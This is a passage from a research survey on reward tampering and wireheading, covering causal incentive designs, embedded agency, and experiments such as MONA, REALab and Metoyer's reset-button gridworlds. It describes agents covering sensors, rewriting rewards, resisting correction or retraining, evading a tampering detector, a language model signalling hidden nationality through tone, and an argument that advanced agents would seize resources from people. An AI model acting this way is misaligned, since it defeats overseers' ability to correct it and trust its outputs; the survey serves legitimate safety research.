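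Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. The designer of an uninfluenceable process therefore has to work out a great deal in advance, including what counts as asking a parent.

### Removing the gain from false inputs

All of these designs protect the reward function, but the agent can still falsify what that function reads. With Oₜ for the way the sensor works at step t, the diagram contains the path

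a₁ → O₂ → o₂ → r₂

A second version of the gridworld illustrates this. The agent sees only four squares, and its reward depends on how many diamonds appeared when it last observed the goal area. One tile adds a fake diamond to the agent's view, and the fakes move with the agent, like a picture taped to a camera lens. The agent gets the highest observed reward by filling all four squares with fakes and then walking to the goal area.

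One remedy is to compute the reward from the whole history of actions and observations. If some deterministic policy reliably does the task, there is a reward function that gives reward only while the agent follows that policy. In this gridworld, it would reward moving one step up, then one step right, then staying put. This design adds arrows to the diagram instead of removing any. The path through O₂ is still there, but the agent gets no reward for using it. The diagram can't show this because it leaves out the numerical values.

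The argument proves that a suitable reward function exists, but gives no practical way to find one. A designer who knew the right policy could program it directly. A history-based reward function cannot prevent its own replacement, since the new function would no longer penalise the change. Designers therefore have to combine it with one of the designs that protect the reward function.

The other remedy generalises Hibbard's model-based utility and computes the reward from the agent's belief about the state. This removes the direct arrow from observation to reward, but observations still affect the reward through the belief. Whether the agent has a reason to interfere with its observations depends on how the reward function turns beliefs into numbers. Suppose a push gets the diamond into the goal area with probability 0.6, and the agent can then either look or keep its camera covered. Let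 b be the probability the agent finally assigns to the diamond being there.

| Reward | Look | Keep the camera covered |
|---|---|---|
| b | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1 if b is at least 0.5, otherwise 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 1 if b is at least 0.95, otherwise 0 | 0.6 | 0 |

The low threshold rewards an agent for not checking its work, while the high one gives it a reason to check. Everitt and colleagues similarly suggest that a reward function should give reward only when the agent has clearly completed the task. They also require that the history contain enough information to show this, and that the reward function interpret beliefs correctly.

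An agent's beliefs become harder to interpret when its model changes. One model might represent 90 per cent confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and its successor might represent the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). A fixed reward function would then reward the opposite behaviour, although the world had not changed. An agent that plans for this has an incentive to preserve its current model, which could mean resisting further training. An agent that assumes that its current model will also guide its later actions has no incentive to influence future models, if the reward function is fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

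### Combining the designs

The designs can be combined because they cut different links. In the combination that Everitt and colleagues spell out, the agent predicts its future beliefs with its current model, scores them with its current reward function, and ignores the possibility that the model or the reward function will change. Under their assumptions, this agent has no incentive to tamper with the reward function or its inputs.

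The agent can also combine uninfluenceable learning with indifference to changes in the learning process. It then plans for future corrections, but has no reason to stop its designers from replacing a faulty learning process with a simpler one.

Apart from history-based rewards, each design either evaluates the future using the current version of something that can change, or makes the reward depend on something the agent cannot tamper with. Under the first approach, the agent's aims can change from one step to the next. The second requires designers to specify more and the agent to do more computation. None of the designs helps if the reward function rewards the wrong thing.

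### From diagrams to trained agents

The simplest of these agents needs a model that predicts the results of any policy and a reward function that it can apply to imagined states. An agent that learns by trial and error from the rewards it receives may have neither. The diagram is also only a model of the agent. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues consider the diagram appropriate when we can predict the system's behaviour well by treating it as a maximiser of the diagram's utilities, even if the system receives no reward after training.

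In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) applied the idea of scoring the future by current standards to two common reinforcement learning algorithms. Their agent learns a model of the reward. When it receives a reward the model did not predict, it trains two copies of itself, one with the new experience and one without. It then scores both copies' policies with its current estimates, and keeps the experience only if the copy trained on it scores at least as well as the other.

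In their version of rocks and diamonds, a switch changes the observed reward for a rock from −1 to +10. The ordinary learner exploited the switch, while the modified agent did about as well as one trained on the true reward. In general, if the agent's estimate of a policy's true value is off by at most ε, accepting an experience can make the predicted policy worse by at most 2ε.

The method needs initial data free of tampering, which in the gridworlds came from versions where tampering was impossible. Without such data, the agent did no better than the ordinary learner in the one environment where the experimenters tried this. A simpler agent that kept its initial reward model fixed and accepted every experience matched an agent trained on the true reward in five of seven environments, so fixing the reward model was often enough. The simpler agent failed badly in one environment where its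 initial model was wrong.

In another environment, a bucket made every square look like a watered tomato plant. The full method worked there only when the experimenters gave the agent a model that tracked the real plants. Like the designs in the diagrams, the method needs a separate remedy for false inputs.

A designer also has to know which arrows belong in the diagram. *Agent Incentives* notes that many of them follow from design choices, but that diagrams are poorly suited to causal relationships that change over time. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls this kind of analysis descriptive, because it starts from a given causal graph, and instead proposes building incentives into a running agent and measuring whether they change its behaviour. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) develops a broader modelling framework from the same tradition,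 and lists reward tampering among the problems that earlier causal models have represented. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025), a language model draws the diagram for its own task, consults it before acting and revises it as it learns more. People can inspect such a diagram, but the test for incentives is unreliable if the model draws the wrong arrows.

Farquhar and colleagues used the test to analyse MONA, their method of training an agent on an overseer's immediate approval. An ordinary learner can have an incentive to control every later state and reward. MONA removes the arrows from later states and rewards to the agent's objective, so the agent can have an incentive to control only the current state, reward and approval.

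The MONA paper tested this with a language model that first rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hint at nationality through tone, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, nationality did not affect the decisions.

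The experimenters then changed how they computed approval. They had a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision and used the result as the score for the rewriting step. This restored a causal link from a later outcome to the present reward, and the model again learned to signal the applicant's nationality through its tone.

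## What changes when the agent is part of its environment?

The basic model places the agent outside the environment, and only actions and percepts pass between them. As Wyeth and Hutter note in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, people often compare AIXI to someone playing a video game. The player watches the screen and presses buttons, but nothing in the game can change how the player decides what to press.

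With this boundary, the model can describe a falsified percept, because the environment produces percepts. It can't describe an agent that rewrites its own utility function, because the utility function u is part of the formula that selects actions, and an action can change only the percepts that follow it.

A detailed world model doesn't solve this. Even if the cleaning robot's model includes the memory chip that stores u, the robot may calculate value as if the original formula will choose every later action. Like the ignorant agent, it then expects to lose nothing by ruining the chip. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) warn that an agent may take high risks if it does not recognise that something outside it could alter its computer or memory.

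Everitt and colleagues' models of self-modification let an action select the agent's next policy or utility function. This is the only way they relax the boundary between agent and environment, since the environment still can't read or change the agent. With a real robot, the owner, other machines and leaking pipes can all affect the chip that runs the agent.

### An agent inside its world

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call an agent outside its world "dualistic" and one inside it "embedded". They illustrate the difference with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game, which is a function from button presses to pictures on a screen. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself. Emmy lives in the real world, which contains her, is too big to fit in her head, and is made of the same material as she is.

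For Alexei, the environment is a function with a slot for his action, so he can compare what each action would lead to. Emmy's action is just another fact about her world, and only one action ever happens. If she knows her own program well enough, she can predict which one. This causes trouble for an agent that has a single belief about its actions and percepts together, because it predicts the result of an action a with

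ρ(e | ha) = ρ(hae) / ρ(ha)

If the agent is certain that it won't take a, then ρ(ha) is 0 and the prediction is undefined. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems (2026)* constructs the smallest model that predicts an agent's actions and observations jointly. Such a model has no outside input, so it describes what this agent will do and observe but provides no way to substitute a different action.

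Reasoning by logical proof can fail too. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent that wants money can take $5 or $10. It takes the $5 if it can prove that this yields more, and otherwise takes the $10. If the sentence "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0" had a proof, the agent would find it and take the $5. Both halves of the sentence would then be true, the second because the agent doesn't take the $10, and in logic "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. A proof of the sentence would therefore make it true. By Löb's theorem, a sentence is provable if one can prove that its provability implies its truth. The agent therefore finds the proof, given enough time, and takes the $5.

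One remedy is for the agent to act at random occasionally, in a way it cannot predict, so that it learns what every action leads to. But an action taken unpredictably may have different results from the same action taken habitually. A security guard might get away with one impulsive theft, but an employer who can judge character would never hire a habitual thief. Similarly, a robot that covers its sensor once at random may learn that nobody objects, even though an owner who could read its program would switch off a robot that planned to cover its sensor.

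Emmy's world model also has to be smaller than her world, because an exact model would have to include her, and therefore itself. One guarantee of Bayesian learning still holds. If one of the agent's hypotheses has an initial weight of w, the agent's predictions are worse than that hypothesis's by at most log₂(1/w) bits in total, however long the agent runs. For a weight of 2⁻²⁰, this is 20 bits. But the guarantee covers only percepts. Demski and Garrabrant point out that when the true world is not among the hypotheses, the agent may estimate hidden variables badly and may misidentify causes, which is a problem for any utility function over states.

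A better model can also lack the objects that the utility function refers to. If the robot replaces a model that has a variable for dirt with one that describes only particles, its utility function no longer applies to anything in the model.

Finally, Emmy consists of parts that can affect each other. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent in which one subsystem forms beliefs and a second uses those beliefs to track how well it is doing. If the second subsystem becomes much more capable than the first, it may try to fool the first. This would be wireheading inside a single agent, although they concede that treating subsystems as agents with their own goals is not very realistic.

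### An environment that computes the agent

Orseau and Ring remove the boundary in two stages. First they put the agent's code and memory into the environment, which can change both. A separate computer of unlimited speed still runs the code, as in their earlier model of the survival agent. In the second stage the environment runs the code as well, so the agent has only as much computing time and memory as its world provides. The value of what has happened before step t is then

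V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) · [ γₜ · u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ) ]

The sum runs over every possible πₜ, the content of the agent's part of the world at step t, and γₜ is the weight of that step. Actions and percepts no longer appear because both are now changes in the same memory. The only remaining choice is the initial program π₁, which has a maximum length in bits. The best agent is the program with the highest value.

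In one example, the world is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. Utility is 1 while a certain pattern of cells, the agent's "heart", is intact, and 0 otherwise. Moving patterns called gliders can destroy the heart, so the best initial program may have to learn about its surroundings to avoid them. The program doesn't need to contain the utility function, which belongs to whoever compares the programs.

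An agent therefore can't raise its value in this model by rewriting a utility function in its memory. But the designer still has to choose what u depends on. Suppose one program makes the robot clean the floor at every step, while another keeps writing "clean" into the robot's memory. With the earlier figures and γ = 0.9, the first program has a value of 8 and the second 0 if u depends on the floor. If u depends on the memory, the first still has a value of 8 but the second has 10, so a designer who picks the program with the highest value will pick the one that deludes the robot.

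Orseau and Ring also show that once an environment contains the agent's code, no reinforcement learner can match every other agent in every environment, even in the long run. For any program, there is an environment that always gives it a reward of 0 but gives every other program a reward of 1. An environment that responds only to actions cannot single out a program in this way.

The model's generality has drawbacks. Demski and Garrabrant object that it defines intelligence from the standpoint of a superintelligent designer who looks at reality from outside, a position Emmy can't take. Wyeth and Hutter think it makes so few assumptions that it may not be a useful theory of intelligence. Orseau and Ring themselves grant that it makes an agent's actions harder to reason about. The heart may even move away from the cells where it started, making it unclear which part of the world is the agent.

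### Opening the boundary part of the way

*Agents Over Cartesian World Models* keeps the boundary but adds the agent's internal states to the model. Four maps connect these with environmental states, observations and actions:

- Observe: the environmental state determines how likely each observation is.
- Orient: the observation changes the agent's internal state, such as its memory.
- Decide: the internal state determines the action.
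- Execute: the action changes the environmental state.

An agent can attach utility to any of the four kinds of variable. The table applies this to the cleaning robot.

| Utility depends on | What the robot values | What it might do |
|---|---|---|
| environmental states | a clean floor | clean |
| observations | the reading "clean" | cover its sensor |
| internal states | a stored belief that the floor is clean | edit its memory |
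| actions | the motion of sweeping | sweep, whether or not there is dirt |

The post calls the agents in the two middle rows "the two wireheaders", but describes wireheading as a confused concept. Both agents maximise utility functions that don't depend on the environment, and it is unclear whether the agent in the last row is wireheading. An agent's behaviour also rarely shows which kind of agent it is. Someone who refuses to enter a perfect virtual reality probably cares about the real world, but they might instead care only about their observations and intensely dislike the experience of entering.

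The formal model can't fully describe the robot that edits its memory. Internal states change only through the orient map, which takes observations as input, so no action can write to memory directly. According to the post, the boundary between agent and environment is not real, and the danger is that an agent that discovers this might start to treat turning itself into a different type of agent as a possible action.

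This matters for a design the post proposes, in which utility depends on the decide map instead of the results of actions. Such an agent would try to implement the decision rule that an overseer most approves of. It would have no direct incentive to tamper with the overseer's feedback, a property inspired by decoupled approval. But if the agent came to regard itself as the entire universe, its decision rule would be another feature of the environment, and the design would lose its advantage.

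Majha and colleagues open the boundary at specific points. Their definition of vulnerability to wireheading compares a dualistic agent with a partially embedded one, which can also affect its rewards, observations or beliefs. Let Π_D be the set of policies for the dualistic agent and Π_P the set for the partially embedded one. The embedded agent is wirehead-vulnerable if

Π_D ≠ Π_P

and strongly wirehead-vulnerable if the two sets have no policy in common. The condition has to hold in every environment where neither set contains all possible policies. A strongly vulnerable agent always wireheads, while a merely vulnerable one may do so only sometimes. Majha and colleagues don't know how to tell the two apart reliably.

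The definition works as intended only if the sets contain just the policies the agent would choose. If the sets contained every policy the agent could carry out, a single extra action would make them differ, even for a robot that never used that action.

Their AIXIjs experiments covered four of the six points in the diagram where an agent can interfere. The grids were 7 to 20 squares on each side, and the agent knew the layout except for the dispenser's position. The experiments did not include tampering with the belief or the rule that updates it. No tile changed the planning program either, so the part of the agent that made decisions was as well protected as Alexei.

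### Rewards stored in movable objects

In AIXIjs, tampering required a special tile. Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, built a simulated world whose physics makes tampering possible. All feedback to the agent passes through registers, which are physical objects in the simulation. Uesato and colleagues, who used REALab to test decoupled approval, describe a register that stores a number as the distance between two blocks, a base and an offset. Pushing the offset block falsifies the next step's feedback, while pushing the base block falsifies all later feedback.

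Suppose a reward of 1 puts the offset block one unit from the base. If the agent pushes the offset block two units further away, it reads a reward of 3, but the next reward puts the block back in its proper place. If the agent instead moves the base two units in the opposite direction, every later reading is 2 too high. Both actions only move a block, but moving the offset block resembles overwriting a single reward, while moving the base resembles altering the reward function.

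The agent can move a block without touching it. Designers can make the registers hard to reach or add checks for signs of tampering. Kumar and colleagues also considered meters that detect tampering, but pointed out that this would amount to assuming that human supervisors can always detect tampering with enough effort.

They believe that avoiding tampering is no harder in REALab than in the real world, so a method that fails there would probably fail in reality too. Success in REALab is weaker evidence, because the simulation offers far fewer ways to tamper than the real world. Tampering is also less likely because the registers play a smaller part in REALab's tasks than people do in real ones. REALab also embeds only the feedback in the simulated world. The agent's neural network and learning algorithm are not objects in that world, so the agent can't damage or rewrite them.

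### Stable pointers to value

Demski and Garrabrant ask how an agent could pursue what people value without having an incentive to take control of whatever represents those values. In their first example, programmers reward AIXI by pressing a button, which gives it a reason to seize the button. The programmers could replace the button with a box inside the agent that evaluates events and penalizes attempts to modify the box. This doesn't help if the agent aims for a high output from the box. But if the agent uses the current box to evaluate the predicted outcome of every plan, a plan to hack the box gets a low score.

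This works if the box contains the right standard. Designers who can't write their values down may instead want the box to score each outcome by how good the owner will judge it to be. The agent then considers giving the owner a drug that makes him care only about taking it. The owner would be fully satisfied afterwards, so the box, working as designed, gives the plan a high score. The table shows how the cleaning robot would score its options under three standards.

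| The box scores an outcome by | Cleaning the room | Drugging the owner |
|---|---|---|
| whether the room is clean | 0.8 | 0 |
| how the owner will judge it afterwards | 0.8 | 1 |
| how the owner would judge it by today's values | 0.8 | 0 |

The last standard rules out the drug, but it also stops the owner from correcting his values later. Hibbard faced the same choice when deciding from what date his agent should take people's values.

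Demski and Garrabrant describe the general problem this way: "Anything marked as the true repository of value gets hacked." They want a stable pointer to value, which is an indirect reference to values that the agent can't optimise directly, and one that doesn't encourage the agent to tamper with the place where they are stored. The pointer also has to pick out the right thing. If the agent recognises humans only moderately well, it might satisfy its standard with something that isn't a contented human but that it classifies as one.

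They consider several explanations for the failure. One is that the owner's judgement is a good guide to ordinary outcomes but unreliable for extreme ones. Another is that a good outcome normally causes a good judgement, so producing the judgement by other means does not make the outcome good. Or the mistake may be to refer to a utility function that the agent should be using. None of these leads directly to a solution.

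Decoupled feedback helps with part of the problem, since the agent no longer has to rely on a corrupt state for information about that state's reward. Another proposal, from Paul Christiano and colleagues, is to make the original person more capable instead of building a successor that has to learn that person's values. The system simulates the person many times, and each copy works on part of a problem. But the copies have to divide up the problem without starting a powerful search that exploits flaws in their criteria.

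Embedding also weakens the case for quantilising agents, which choose at random among good options instead of taking the best one. Demski and Garrabrant point out that such an agent has no special reason to preserve this restraint when it improves itself or builds a successor.

### Universal agents that predict themselves

Several recent theories attempt to model AIXI as part of its world. Wyeth and Hutter analyse the most direct attempt, "joint AIXI", which uses a single universal belief for both its actions and its percepts. It therefore treats its own actions as evidence about which program is generating the entire history.

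This can prevent it from learning even a trivial environment in which each action is 0 or 1 and the percept repeats it. For some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI gives to the whole run of correct percepts shrinks towards 0, whereas ordinary AIXI's never falls below a fixed positive number. If joint AIXI rescales its probabilities at every step so that they add up to 1, it eventually learns to predict any deterministic environment that keeps producing percepts, whatever actions it takes. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether this result extends to environments with randomness, or whether joint AIXI would ever choose the action sequences that prevent learning itself.

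Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of reflective AIXI, which researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute developed. This agent can consult an oracle that answers questions about programs, including programs that use the same oracle. When a definite answer would lead to a paradox, the oracle answers at random. Reflective AIXI can therefore include agents like itself among its hypotheses, which AIXI can't do. But it still has unlimited computing power, and they consider it an open question how it would treat its own improvement.

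*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends this approach. The agent's hypotheses are "universes" that contain both the agent and its surroundings, and the agent predicts its own actions as well as its percepts. If the true universe is among the hypotheses, the predictions converge to the correct probabilities. The agent also treats its choices as evidence about similar agents, so it would cooperate with an exact copy of itself in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

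The same reasoning can strengthen dogmatic beliefs, because an agent might take any departure from its usual policy as evidence that it lives in a universe with low rewards. The theory also leaves out cases where the agent or its environment modifies the agent's policy. In the theory, the agent can be uncertain about what its program is, but nothing can overwrite that program.

Ring and Orseau's result about reward-seeking agents still holds in these theories. The agent still receives its reward as part of a percept, and their argument works for any belief that assigns a high enough probability to the delusion box.

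The result for utility functions over states still holds as a claim about incentives. An agent that scores predicted states with its current utility function has no incentive to falsify its percepts, even if its world model is crude. But with a crude model, the states it scores highly may not be good ones.

The theorem that realistic agents preserve their goals is less secure when the agent is part of its environment. The theorem assumes that the agent maximises perfectly and that its percepts don't depend on its code, and both assumptions can fail for an embedded agent. As with the Simpleton Gambit, an owner who can read a robot's program can give it a reason to rewrite its utility function, for instance by threatening to switch it off unless it does.

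## Do trained agents seek the reward signal itself?

Most of the results so far concern agents that maximise some quantity by definition. Engineers instead train a neural network by letting it act and adjusting it so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. The trained network may pursue reward, or it may pursue something that accompanied reward during training, such as a clean floor. A theorem about reward maximisers applies to it only in the first case.

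Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in 2022 that a sufficiently advanced agent would interfere with the source of its reward. In the same year, Alex Turner argued that trained agents generally do not aim for reward.

### A magic box and a camera

Cohen explains the argument in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. It starts with a magic box that displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera films the number, a program reads it from the image, and the agent receives it as its reward. The box is never wrong, so the designers have made no mistake about the goal.

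The agent has to learn what its reward depends on. Two explanations fit everything it has seen:

- The distal model: the reward is the number on the box.
- The proximal model: the reward is the number the camera sees.

The distal and proximal models make different predictions only if something comes between the box and the camera. Suppose the box shows 0.6 and the agent holds a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the lens. The distal model predicts a reward of 0.6 and the proximal model predicts 1. The agent receives 1, so it drops the distal model. From then on it maximises the number the camera records, which is easier to do with a sheet of paper than by improving the world.

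Cohen lists six assumptions behind the conclusion:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It does not consider the distal model far more plausible than the proximal one to begin with.
4. An experiment that separates the two models costs little.
5. Some sequence of actions would give the agent lasting control over its reward.
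6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat less capable opponents, including people, in a contest that it is possible to win.

The first four lead to the experiment with the paper. The last two lead to something worse, because people would switch off an agent that merely covered its camera. An agent with a long horizon gains from making its control of the reward more secure, for instance by raising the probability of full reward for the next million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷. Its objective does not penalise the energy this takes. As the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* summarises the result, the agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy and leave them none for growing food.

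The second and fourth assumptions depend on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose honest work earns 0.8 per step, a test costs one step's reward, and the agent gives the proximal model a probability of 0.01. If that model is right, the agent can earn 1 instead of 0.8 on each of the n steps that remain. Testing is worthwhile if

0.01 · 0.2 · n > 0.8

which means n > 400. With only five steps left, the agent would test only if it gave the proximal model a probability above 0.8. The reward-seeking agent with the delusion box also needed a probability of about 0.8, because it had to choose without a trial. A cheap test and a long future make a slight suspicion sufficient.

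Cohen thinks the third assumption fails for some agents. The rules of chess give a chess program a very simple explanation of its rewards. The rival explanation involves a planet, a computer on it and a way to interfere with that computer, so the program would never use a move to test it. An agent that works in the physical world has to understand cameras and computers anyway, so the proximal model adds little complexity.

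An interviewer asked whether designers could show the agent during training that rewards from a covered camera do not count. If they pressed a button to mark such rewards as invalid, the proximal model would need one more condition, that the reward is what the camera sees while nobody presses the button. Cohen thinks enough complications of this kind might make an agent disregard the proximal model, and would like researchers to investigate this.

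The argument does not imply that moderately capable agents will tamper. If people can overpower an agent, tampering gets it switched off, and it loses reward. Good behaviour by such agents is therefore weak evidence against the conclusion.

Cohen also describes designs that avoid the conclusion. One places the agent in a sealed room with an operator and has it count only the rewards it receives before the operator leaves, so it gains nothing from plans that would bring reward later, outside the room. Another is a pessimistic agent, which judges each plan by the worst outcome that any of its plausible models predicts. Some model will predict a bad outcome for a plan unlike anything the agent has tried, so the agent prefers familiar actions.

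### Reward that shapes habits

Turner rejects a premise of all six assumptions, that the agent is trying to get reward. In the kind of training Turner considers, reward determines how an algorithm changes the network, and the network need not represent or want it. Suppose a robot receives reward whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens whatever produced that behaviour, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. If the robot later finds out that a button triggers the reward, it evaluates the plan of pressing the button by the standards it has already learned, which concern rubbish. It may understand exactly where its reward comes from and still not want to press the button.

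On Hear This Idea, the interviewer compared this to dog breeding. A breeder picks the puppy that does best at some task out of ten, breeds from it, and does the same with the next litter. The dogs get better at the task, but none of them has to know about the selection or want to be chosen.

The arithmetic of a policy gradient method shows how tampering could still take hold. Suppose the cleaning robot covers its sensor with probability p, which earns 1, and otherwise cleans, which earns 0.8 on average. In a common version of the method, the average push towards covering the sensor is proportional to

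p · (1 − p) · (1 − 0.8)

This is 0.05 if p is ½, about 0.002 if p is 0.01, and 0 if the robot never covers its sensor. A planner with a correct belief would cover the sensor at once, even if it had never done so. The trained robot first has to cover it by chance, and each time it does, training makes it a little more likely to do so again. Proofs that a learning algorithm finds the best policy usually require the agent to keep trying every action, which a robot in the physical world can't safely do.

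Cohen replies that the argument can be made without the word "reward". An agent might play a series of unfamiliar video games, fifty rounds of each. To do well, it has to treat some observation, such as the score on the screen, as evidence about what it should be doing. It can then interfere with that observation. Cohen would describe an agent that "just wants to win at chess" as one that is certain its reward comes from winning. Such an agent violates the third assumption, and Cohen considers it less useful when it has to discover its task as it goes along.

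This reply works best for agents that learn new tasks after training. An agent whose tasks all resemble those it trained on can rely on habits instead of looking for evidence about its goal. Cohen concedes that training can produce such an agent for narrow tasks.

Evolution is the main example on Turner's side. It selected people for the number of their descendants, but few people make that their aim, so selecting for a quantity does not guarantee creatures that pursue it. Cohen answers that evolution is slow and acts only on what actually happens, so it has not had time to adapt people to sperm banks. A learning algorithm with a model of the world can also train on imagined situations, in which the usual signs of success no longer go with reward. This training would favour reward seekers, but only if some of the imagined situations reward something other than doing the task.

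The two sides also disagree about how many algorithms the objection covers. Turner addressed methods such as policy gradients, which train a network without planning. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern considers reward the target of a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments to settle the matter. A system that searches through future actions for the highest predicted reward is more like AIXI than Turner's robot is.

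### Planners with learned desires

In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Steven Byrnes describes an agent that does plan. It learns a model of the world and a second model that predicts its rewards. It can't use the real reward function to evaluate imagined situations, because it learns about that function only by receiving rewards.

Byrnes divides the system into a planner, whose desires attach to concepts in its world model, and a simple rule that edits those desires. If the planner values an event at 10 and the reward turns out to be −5, the rule lowers the value of the concepts the planner was using at the time. The rule has no understanding of the world, so its choice of which concept to credit or blame is a guess.

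The planner will seek the reward signal itself only if the rule attaches value to the concept of that signal. Byrnes gives two reasons why it may not. First, if credit goes to what slightly precedes an unexpected reward, the signal arrives too late to get much of it. Second, the first concept to predict a reward well tends to keep the credit, which Byrnes calls "finders keepers". For example, a child learns that eating candy feels good, and only years later learns that certain brain signals accompany the feeling. By then candy already predicts the reward, so the rule has no error to correct.

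Suppose a clean floor always brings the cleaning robot a reward of 1, and the robot has learned to value a clean floor at 1. It then discovers that an electrical signal accompanies every reward. The next reward produces an error of 1 − 1 = 0, so the signal's value stays at 0 and the robot has no incentive to trigger it. If the robot had known about both from the start and the learning rule had split the credit equally, the signal and the clean floor would each be worth 0.5 alone and 1 together.

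The second robot has what Byrnes calls a weak wireheading drive, meaning that it wants more reward, other things being equal. A robot with a strong drive would care only about reward. Byrnes thinks almost all people have at most the weak kind. A bias towards concepts that are simple functions of sensory input would make a robot more likely to want the reward signal itself, since the rule might then credit the signal before it credits the floor. Byrnes therefore leaves open whether a robot would want to grab the remote control that rewards it.

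The first robot's indifference also depends on its experience. If it triggers the signal by accident, it receives 1 where it expected 0, and the rule makes the signal more desirable. Cohen's experiment with the sheet of paper could have the same effect, but the agent would first have to want to run it. Byrnes differs from Cohen here. The planner may form an accurate proximal model of its reward and still prefer clean floors, because predicting reward accurately doesn't by itself make the planner want it.

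An agent with no desire for reward may still interfere with it. Byrnes expects a planner to sabotage, by default, the rule that edits its desires, because that rule threatens whatever the planner now wants. A realistic agent resists correction in much the same way. A reader of *Clarifying wireheading terminology* similarly argued that tampering with the machinery that hands out rewards would be an excellent way for an agent to preserve its current values. The reader also suggested that an agent whose values came from a language model might rate a plan highly just because the plan was described as making the agent feel wonderful.

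### A capped reward that the agent can refill

The arguments above compare what agents would gain from tampering. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Chase Metoyer tested a case where that gain is tiny and the best policy still does the task.

The agents move around small grids. In the DoorKey task, an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, it has to use a key to open a door and then pick up a ball within 270 steps. An agent that succeeds at step t gets a reward of 1 − 0.9 · t/T, where T is the time limit, and an agent that fails gets 0.

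Metoyer added a second reward based on three needs: seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors. Each need h is a number between 0 and 1. It starts at 0.5, grows slightly at every step, and falls when the agent does the corresponding thing. The total drive is

D = h₁² + h₂² + h₃²

and the agent's reward at each step is the amount by which D falls. The starting drive is 3 · 0.5² = 0.75. Over a whole episode the rewards add up to

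(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_{T−1} − D_T) = D₀ − D_T

Every intermediate term cancels, and D_T cannot be negative, so the total is at most 0.75. Metoyer proves that the same cap holds with discounting.

In some runs the agent could also press a button that reset all three needs to 0. Pressing it at the first step gives the full reward of 0.75. If the needs then grow by 1/160 per step and nothing else relieves them, each reaches 0.0625 after ten steps. The agent loses 3 · 0.0625², or about 0.012, as they grow, and pressing the button again only recovers that loss. Metoyer classifies this as input tampering, because the needs are the reward function's inputs.

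An agent that only presses the button can therefore earn no more than 0.75. The shortest solution in DoorKey typically takes 17 steps, which earns about 0.98 for the task alone. An agent that presses the button first and then solves the task can collect most of both rewards. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each task and, for every layout, found a route that solved the task and earned more than the cap. Where the agents could tamper, the best routes found involved pressing the button once or twice and earned at least 1.46 after discounting.

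Metoyer trained the agents with PPO, a policy gradient method, for two million steps per run. A run counted as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90 per cent of episodes over the last tenth of training. In DoorKey, agents with the reset action solved 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 for agents without it. In KeyCorridor, agents with the reset action solved none of their 20 runs, and agents without it solved all 20.

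When Metoyer replayed the final DoorKey policies, they earned only about 0.7 in total, less than half of what the best routes earn. The agents had failed to learn to maximise their own reward, whereas Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent uses its delusion box because that is the best policy. An analysis of incentives would have predicted an agent that presses the button once or twice and then heads for the goal.

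The agents did not spend most of their time pressing the button either. Their choices stayed close to random. A random policy would press the button on 14 per cent of steps. The trained agents pressed it on 6 to 10 per cent of steps when the needs grew slowly and on 19 to 27 per cent when the needs grew faster. They picked up the key in most episodes but rarely opened the door. Metoyer concludes that PPO failed to learn the task, and considers this a safer summary than saying it learned to tamper.

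Metoyer's explanation, which the experiments did not test, is that a random policy already nearly satisfies the agent's needs. It presses the button about 91 times in a full DoorKey episode, which would keep the needs low and earn most of the reward the cap allows. The frequent small rewards from the button would then mask the rare reward for reaching the goal. The training records fit this account. In 79 of the 80 DoorKey runs, the agent reached the goal at least once, usually early. But of the 77 runs that went on to fail, only 7 had partly learned the task before losing it.

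Charging for each press restored the task. The table shows the results for one DoorKey setting, with 20 runs in each row.

| Cost per press | Runs solved | Typical share of steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 | 0% |
| no reset action | 20 | 0% |

On a simplified grid, a perfect planner stops pressing the button once the penalty for pressing exceeds about 0.011, because tampering without a penalty gains it only about 0.012. Metoyer had expected PPO agents to keep pressing at a penalty of 0.1 and to solve only about 3 of 20 runs. They solved all 20, though they learned more slowly than agents without the button.

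The penalty in REALab failed because the agent learned to evade the detector. Metoyer's penalty applied to every press, and the agent could not disguise one. Metoyer's result is therefore encouraging only where a designer can recognise every act of tampering.

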